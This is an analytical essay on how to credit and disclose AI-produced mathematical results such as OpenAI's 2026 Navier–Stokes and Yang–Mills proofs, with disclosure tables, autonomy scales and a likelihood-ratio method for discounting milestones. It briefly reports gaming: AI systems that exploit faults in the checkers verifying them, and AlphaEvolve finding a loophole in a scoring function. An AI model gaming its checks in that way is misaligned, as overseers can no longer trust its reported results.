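OpenAI was fairly open about the computing behind its Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), the company said its roughly 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. A dispute over credit still broke out, because the main doubt was about where the ideas came from.

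Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem privately with Levent Alpöge for about a year. They used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models, and built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. By 15 August they had key results on related equations. OpenAI says it started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved, and reached its own result on 5 September.

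Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." The magazine also reported Buckmaster's allegation that Bubeck would not say whether the model's training had involved user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts to Codex. A disclosure needs to cover both prompting and training, because a denial about prompts doesn't show whether the training used user data.

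The rumour itself may have helped. AlphaEvolve found much smaller Nikodym sets once people told it what size was possible. Similarly, a company that hears somebody has solved a problem has more reason to expect an expensive search to succeed. OpenAI disclosed the rumour and said it had tried its new model on several problems.

Readers also need to know exactly what the system proved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof made a narrower claim than the announcement. The proof shows that a fluid's motion can break down when a smooth external force acts on it. This solves the prize problem as written, but many experts had imagined it without such a force.

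### Missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

The Yang–Mills proof that OpenAI announced in October 2026 is the clearest example of what a computer check can miss. Physicists have used quantum Yang–Mills theory for decades to describe elementary particles, but nobody had proved that it can be constructed without contradictions in four-dimensional space-time. In *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, Antipov (2026) explains that the proof divides space-time into tiny cells and then shrinks them towards a continuous limit. Earlier attempts had serious difficulty at that step.

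OpenAI gave the proof to five invited physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, and let them decide when to publish it. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* that an advisory group of nine mathematicians asked for publication without delay. Lausson (2026) wrote in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* that the physicists refused to release the 1,147 pages until they had checked them.

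In November, the committee accepted the proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles. It also found two faults, which it described on 25 November in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

The first concerned the statement of the theorem. Lean can't check whether that statement means what the announcement says, so Douglas and colleagues had spent early November comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

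The second fault was that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited." Lean could not have caught this, and Feng and colleagues had warned months earlier that formal verification can't guarantee accurate attribution. Models can reuse an idea from their training data without recording where it came from, so someone who knows the field has to look for the source.

This is especially hard when nobody fully understands the proof. Antipov reports that the committee, which used OpenAI's own Astra model to study the code, acknowledged that its understanding was still incomplete.

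The missing credit is no reason to doubt the theorem, but an inventory of human inputs should include the earlier work, just as FunSearch's includes Edel's construction. How much this lowers the system's share depends on how many of the hard steps the earlier researchers had already taken, which the committee's statement does not discuss.

The committee concluded that a group like itself should hold such material for a short, fixed period, then release it with an account of what the material does and doesn't establish. But it thought the physics community should set that policy, and that until then it should not delay any further releases. It released OpenAI's remaining material the same day, marked as unassessed. A fixed period seems a good compromise. The check found real faults, but if the material is kept secret indefinitely, people whose work is missing from the references can't point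 out the omission.

### What to disclose

Davis's list covers human time, attempts, computing and failures. The two disputes are reasons to add the exact claim, the sources and the checking. The last item to disclose is a description of the system, including its harness.

| Item | What to state | Doubt it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The theorem or score, with its conditions | Is this the result that the headline describes? |
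| System | Model version, harness, and anything changed during the work | Did the model do this, or the software around it? |
| Human input | Hours by expertise, and the exact wording of any advice | Did an expert supply the main idea? |
| Attempts | All runs and settings, including earlier versions | Was the success lucky? |
| Failures | Every problem tried, with the outcome | How often does the system succeed? |
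| Computing | Total for all runs, in money, tokens or chip time | Could a simpler method do as well with the same budget? |
| Sources | Earlier work used, relevant training data, and what the team knew beforehand | Whose ideas were these? |
| Checking | Who wrote the formal statement, who checked it, and their ties to the developer | Can outsiders rely on the result? |

"Checked in Lean" is too brief for the last row. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, says that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal only after some tests. Lean has had a soundness bug, and AI systems sometimes exploit faults in whatever checks them. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and five weeks later nobody had systematically run these tests. A disclosure should therefore list the tests and their results.

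A shorter version of the same items works for benchmark scores. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a good example. On 489 software tasks, the model scored 63.7% with a simple harness and 70.3% with one that generated several solutions, discarded those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose from the rest. Because the announcement gives both scores, a reader can see that the larger harness and its extra computing added 6.6 points.

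### Separate scales for autonomy and significance

The full list is too long for a headline or a database entry, so Feng and colleagues propose a summary with two scales, inspired by the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles. One scale describes who did the work: people with secondary help from AI, people and AI together, or essentially the AI alone. The other describes how much the result matters to mathematics, from level 0 for negligible novelty to level 4 for a landmark breakthrough.

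The table shows how they classified their own results with Aletheia.

| | Primarily human | Collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: Minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: Publishable research | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Generalization of Erdős 1051; independence polynomials | Eigenweights |
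| 3: Major advance | | | |
| 4: Landmark breakthrough | | | |

Separate scales for autonomy and importance make it harder to pass off an autonomous result as an important one. Feng and colleagues' abstract lists "autonomous solutions to four open questions" among their milestones, and their table rates three of the four as having negligible novelty. People contributed substantially to four of the five results at level 2. Problem 1051 appears twice because Aletheia solved the original alone, and people then worked with it on a more general version that was worth a paper.

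The significance scale doesn't measure difficulty. Every olympiad problem already has a solution before the contest, so even AlphaProof's proof of P6 would presumably rate 0.

A level also can't show how a project began. Aletheia calculated the eigenweights with no human intervention, using methods from a field that the mathematicians who had defined the problem did not know well. But they had already worked out some examples and had put one family of eigenweights, whose answer they knew, into an internal benchmark. No model could solve that case at first. When the olympiad model eventually did, the mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and used it to replace the proofs in their paper. They gave Aletheia the general problem only after that. "Essentially autonomous" is a fair description of the mathematics in the later paper, but people had chosen the problem with good evidence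 that a model could solve it.

Feng and colleagues therefore also propose "human–AI interaction cards", which record what people asked and what the system answered, and have published their full prompts and outputs. A card is more useful than a level for deciding credit, because a reader can see whether a message contained a mathematical idea. For the eigenweights, a good card would start with the benchmark problem rather than Aletheia's first prompt.

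### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy by what the user does while the agent works. At level 1, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives feedback and general direction. At level 4, the user only approves actions, and at level 5, the user only observes.

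This gives more detail than Feng and colleagues' three columns. In the first round of First Proof, for example, OpenAI's staff acted roughly as consultants when they suggested which strategies to retry, while Aletheia's team only observed.

The levels describe a single run, however, and leave out the work before and after it. A mathematician who spends a month formulating a problem for AlphaEvolve and then leaves it running overnight is an observer during that run. The essay also treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a high level is weak evidence of a capable model. Its example is an agent that can use only a calculator, which has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised but can do very little. Similarly, FunSearch could run for days without anyone stepping in, although its model only completed short functions.

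The essay's "user" can also be another AI agent. In a team of 10,000 agents, an agent that constantly consults the others might rate low on this scale even if no person is involved. Anyone who reports a level for such a system should say whether the user is a person.

Terence Tao's public record of AI work on Erdős problems sorts contributions by category instead of level. It separates proofs that AI systems produced on their own from work done with people, searches that found an old solution, and formalizations of known proofs. Tao warns that the problems vary enormously in difficulty. An advantage of a public record like this is that others can correct an entry if someone finds an earlier proof, whereas the original press release usually stays unchanged.

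### What publishers and mathematicians ask for

Publishers require much less. In January 2023, the preprint server arXiv told authors to report significant use of generative AI, take responsibility for everything in their papers and not list an AI tool as an author. *Nature* adopted similar rules that month and asked authors to describe their use of language models in the methods section or the acknowledgements. These rules hold authors accountable, but authors could comply by naming the model in one sentence, without mentioning the harness, the failed runs or the advice people gave.

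The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists missing attribution among five risks, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

Some objections go beyond disclosure. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complains that mathematicians never asked for this work. It also cites the advisory group's position that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models. Better disclosure would not satisfy critics who think OpenAI shouldn't have run the experiment, but it would give both sides the same facts.

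### A short disclosure for AlphaProof

DeepMind's 2024 olympiad result shows how much can fit into a short statement. The version below has fewer than 150 words.

> On the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points. AlphaProof proved P1, P2 and P6 in Lean, taking two to three days on each, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved P4 in 19 seconds. Neither solved P3 or P5. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, which took more than a day for P5. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidates for each required answer. AlphaProof refuted nearly all the wrong candidates for P1 and P2, but only 7% for P6. For each problem, a copy of AlphaProof's network trained on variants of that problem, mostly generated by Gemini. The team fixed all settings beforehand. Preparation used about 180,000 TPU-days, 2,500 hand-translated problems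 and the community library Mathlib. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs. The staff hours, the chips used during the contest, and who or what selected P6's answer are not public.

The last sentence is as useful as the rest because an assessor can learn from it what to ask next. Without it, a reader might assume that nobody helped select the answer to P6. DeepMind could fill in all three gaps, probably without making the statement much longer.

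### Objections from developers and readers

Developers who assign their own levels have a stake in the result. Feng and colleagues were modest about the Erdős problems, but another company might not be. Their label "publishable research" meant that they had submitted the papers, not that a journal had accepted them. They say that the mathematical community should settle the details of the scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that an outside body could issue certificates of autonomy. Publishing transcripts is an easier safeguard, since anyone who disagrees with a level can then propose another. Outside reviewers may also have ties to the developer. The Yang–Mills committee worked at OpenAI's invitation but still criticized the company.

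Companies may also object that a full disclosure would reveal trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern about training methods but less so about most of the list. OpenAI published the number of agents, messages, tokens and hours behind its Navier–Stokes proof, even though the model was unreleased and, according to the company, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). A mathematician's prompts are rarely commercially sensitive. A company that won't publish its computing budget can give a ratio, as Feng and colleagues did in reporting that Deep Think used about twice as much computing as Aletheia. An outside assessor could inspect anything more sensitive in confidence.

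The expert time required is a more serious problem. Software can log prompts, runs and tokens with little effort, but tracing ideas to earlier work takes experts. Five physicists needed about two weeks to check one Yang–Mills proof. If an expert could trace the sources of one paper in a day, OpenAI's 722 papers would take about three working years. It makes sense to ask for a full search only when a developer presents a result as a milestone, and to label the rest as unassessed, as the committee did. But OpenAI chose to release all 722 papers at once, so it should bear much of the burden of checking them.

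Finally, headlines may drop every qualification, even when the disclosure is careful. Davis cites *Nature*'s news story on AlphaEvolve, which called the system a "general-purpose science AI", although it works only on problems whose solutions a program can score. Developers sometimes write such headlines themselves. OpenAI explains just below the title of *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) that GPT-5.2 proposed a formula, a different internal model proved it and the human authors verified it. Anthropic, a competitor, adds that the paper's main result was the physics, which would have been interesting even without the simplified formula.

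Developers can put the most important qualification in the same sentence as the claim, even though they can't control what newspapers print. DeepMind's headline in 2024 was "AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems". A headline such as "AI proves three olympiad problems in days, after experts translate them" would have been shorter and harder to misread.

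## Deciding how far to discount a milestone

Even with a complete disclosure, how far readers should discount a milestone's headline depends on what they want to know. Levent Alpöge chose the approach for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude supplied much of the mathematics. The proof is therefore very strong evidence that an expert working with Claude can do what experts alone had failed to do for 167 years. It is much weaker evidence that Claude could have found the proof from the statement of the problem alone, and even weaker evidence that universities will soon need fewer mathematicians.

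### The system, the model or the remaining work

For someone with a problem to solve, the whole system deserves the credit, because that is what they will use. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians behind the 67-problem study of AlphaEvolve, told Quanta Magazine that he now spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. Geordie Williamson, who worked on the hypercube discovery, can do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken two weeks, although most of these experiments fail. The time mathematicians save is the same regardless of how the work is divided between the model and the software around it.

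A harness is also easy to copy, and sometimes easy to build. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who solved some combinatorial conjectures with a custom AI pipeline run from her laptop. There is little reason to discount a milestone for a harness that a school student could build. Expert advice is different, because someone who copies AlphaEvolve's software doesn't also get the help of the specialist who knew that Singer sets would be useful.

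Other people want to know what a model can do on problems that nobody has prepared it for. Dwarkesh Patel gave a good reason to care about this in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because other laboratories prepare their slides differently and the biologist will have a different task tomorrow. Employers value people partly because they can learn each new task without custom training. By the same reasoning, a milestone that took a custom-built harness is weak evidence of how the model will do on the next problem.

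Patel's argument also applies to training. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the improvement on benchmarks to the billions of dollars that companies pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. An assessor should allow for this work as well as for the harness.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more interested in how much work people still have to do. Commenting on a chart that Anthropic published in September 2026, he distinguishes between delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process and making faster progress. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since many companies have AI write nearly all the code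 but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

For Narayanan's purposes, even a proof that a model wrote alone needs a discount if people had to choose the problem and interpret the answer. But some of this human work may be habit, and a company in a hurry could drop it. Narayanan would regard that as a loss because he thinks the human bottleneck helps people stay in control of AI.

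### The discount as a likelihood ratio

The same calculation works for all of these purposes. The assessor first states the ability in question, such as proving research-level theorems without expert advice. The next step is to compare how probable the result was in two cases:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the model has the ability) / P(result, if the model lacks it but has this harness).

By Bayes's rule, the assessor multiplies the prior odds that the model has the ability by this ratio to get the odds after the result. The table shows two cases with invented numbers, both starting from odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance.

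| | Unaided result | Heavily engineered result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the ability | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of success without it | 10% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 8 | 1.5 |
| Odds after a success | 2 to 1 | 3 to 8 |
| Chance of the ability after a success | 67% | 27% |
| Chance of the ability after a failure | 5% | 6% |

For the unaided result, 1/4 × 8 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. For the engineered result, 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375, or odds of 3 to 8, a probability of 3/11. The engineered system was more likely to succeed in both cases, but its success is much weaker evidence about the model because it would probably have succeeded anyway.

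Baselines and ablations help estimate the chance of success without the ability. For example, general-purpose optimization software found a better packing of 32 circles than AlphaEvolve did, without using a language model. The chance of success without mathematical ability in the model is therefore close to 1, and so is the ratio. This means the packing is hardly any evidence about the model in either direction, and the assessor's estimate stays at about the original 20% rather than falling to zero.

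Unreported attempts also lower the ratio. Suppose a model with the ability succeeds in 30% of runs and a model without it succeeds in 1%. A success in a single run then has a ratio of 30. If the team made 100 runs and reports only that at least one succeeded, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because at least one success was almost certain with the ability and had a 63% chance without it. The team can restore most of the lost evidence by reporting the number of successes, since 30 out of 100 would be almost impossible without the ability.

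Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Five independent results with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6 (1.5⁵), nearly as high as the ratio for the unaided result. But results that share a harness or an adviser are not independent, because the same help could explain all of them. An assessor should therefore check whether the results came from different people and software before multiplying their ratios.

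### Too small a discount, and too large

Someone who ignores the harness will treat the engineered result as an unaided one and put the chance at 67% instead of 27%. This mistake is easy to make with the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) puts OpenAI's computing bill at $15 million or more. Spread over 10,000 agents for 88 hours, $15 million is about $17 per agent per hour. The work also built on other mathematicians' research. "AI solves Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours" leaves out both the bill and the earlier research, which makes it sound as if a subscriber could repeat the result in a few days.

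The length of a proof can mislead in the same way. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis originally had 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary and did not measure how much mathematics the system had done.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a result entirely because part of the harness did work that later models will do themselves. A sceptic who dismissed AlphaProof's 2024 score because experts had translated the problems would have been proved wrong within a year, when models could solve such problems without that translation.

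A sensible judgement about AI can quickly go out of date. In January 2026, Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, was telling audiences that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. In *The Future of Mathematics*, the slides for a November talk, Avigad (2026) listed that statement under "Ancient History" and wrote that AI had suddenly become very good at proving theorems. In January he had also called the technology promising and predicted a long-term impact, so he was wrong mainly about the timing.

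To avoid the second mistake, an assessor can give separate answers for the current model and for models a year from now. In the engineered example, the current model had a 27% chance of having the ability, which leaves a 73% chance that it lacks it. If later models absorb half of all such harness parts within a year (another invented number), half of that 73%, or about 36%, is the chance that a model will gain the ability in that time. The total is 64%, close to the 67% that the unaided result gave for the current model. An assessor can therefore apply a large discount today and still expect the ability soon. The total depends heavily on the assumed half, and famous cases of absorption are a poor guide to that fraction.

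### Moving the goalposts

People who discount milestones are often accused of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after AI has met it. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes this accusation forcefully. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a major problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Now that this has happened, he objects to a "neverending shell game" in which people say that the latest achievement never mattered and name a new one that would. He asks whether this year's news, if sent back twenty years, would have looked like the start of an AI takeoff. He thinks it obviously would have.

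Patel defended some goalpost-moving in December 2025. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work requires more than he had realized. He still thought this about GPT-6 in November 2026, writing in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that it could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not edit his videos.

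Aaronson's test is fair for predictions about mathematics. Anyone who said in 2006 that solving a Millennium Prize problem would show great mathematical ability should accept that AI systems now have that ability, however credit is divided between the model and its harness. The test works less well for predictions about work in general, because many people in 2006 would have assumed that a machine with this ability could also edit videos. That assumption turned out to be false, so people can reasonably revise predictions that rested on it. They can also revise a prediction if an audit finds help that nobody had allowed for, but not merely because AI met the standard.

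The best protection is to state the discount before the result is known. After a success, it is easy to think of ways in which the harness might have done the work, and each one raises the estimated chance of success without the ability. An assessor can prevent this by writing down four things in advance:

- the ability in question and the current odds that the model has it;
- the help and computing that the attempt may use;
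- the two chances of success, with and without the ability;
- what would count as a failure, and the odds after one.

The last item is a useful check on consistency. In the invented example, a failure by the heavily engineered system lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 6%, because a model with the ability would almost certainly have succeeded with so much help. A sceptic who would count a failure as evidence against the ability must therefore count a success as some evidence for it. If neither result would change the odds, the test is not worth running.

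Companies often announce results that no outsider knew they were attempting, so an assessor can't always set a discount for a particular problem beforehand. The assessor can instead set one for each type of harness, such as a single prompt, a reusable search loop or a loop with expert advice, and apply it to new results. Some of these discounts will be wrong, but later tests of the model alone will show whether they were too large or too small.

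### What Patel and Erdil would have to assume

How much credit people give a milestone can change their forecasts a lot. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

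Progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel lists a model that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, an olympiad gold medal in 2025, solutions to open Erdős problems earlier in 2026, and then the Navier–Stokes proof. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, describes almost the same sequence and expects the trend to last another year, though he finds this hard to imagine. Forecasters had good reason to discount the Erdős results, because some of the answers were already in the literature. But even a forecaster who discounted every item heavily would have had to raise the odds several times.

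The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks the abilities matter even less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models and don't need a theory of why it works.

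This reply depends on AI research already having the inputs that people supplied for the mathematics, above all a precise goal and a reliable way to check progress. Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, argued that most of the work lies in defining a measure that AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He is right that the first is precise and has guided the field for years. But AlphaEvolve found a loophole even in a carefully designed score for a solved mathematical problem, so Wu's objection still applies to any new measure.

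Patel also has to assume that AI can take over the work of improving training data. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, than better model designs did. Patel points out that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic generation, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This is good evidence about pre-training, but it is less relevant to the questions and example answers that Millidge says companies pay experts to write.

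In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades, so Erdil's forecast may have moved about 15 years closer, if both dates refer to roughly the same thing.

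Erdil can accept the mathematical results without discounting them. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could keep making rapid progress with a fixed supply of computing and roughly fixed data. If computing is the limit, progress could be slow even with no human contribution. Full automation also covers far more than AI research or mathematics, so Erdil could believe that models proved these theorems with little help and still expect many other jobs to need people for years.

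A rough calculation shows how little human work a large speedup in research would allow. Suppose that AI does its part of the research instantly, while people do theirs one step at a time and no faster than before. If people's part took a fraction h of the original time, progress can be at most 1/h times as fast. Erdil describes an intelligence explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speedup, so h could be at most 5%. Patel imagines fitting the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year, so h could be up to about 17%.

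Both figures are far from current practice. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. Patel's argument depends on the rapid growth since February continuing until people are responsible for only a small part of the time, while Narayanan expects the last part to be the hardest to remove. The calculation would be too strict if people could work in parallel with the AI or skip some of their steps, and too generous if experiments took a long time to run.

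Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These predictions would be better tests if he specified the harness, which made a large difference to the ARC-AGI-3 scores.
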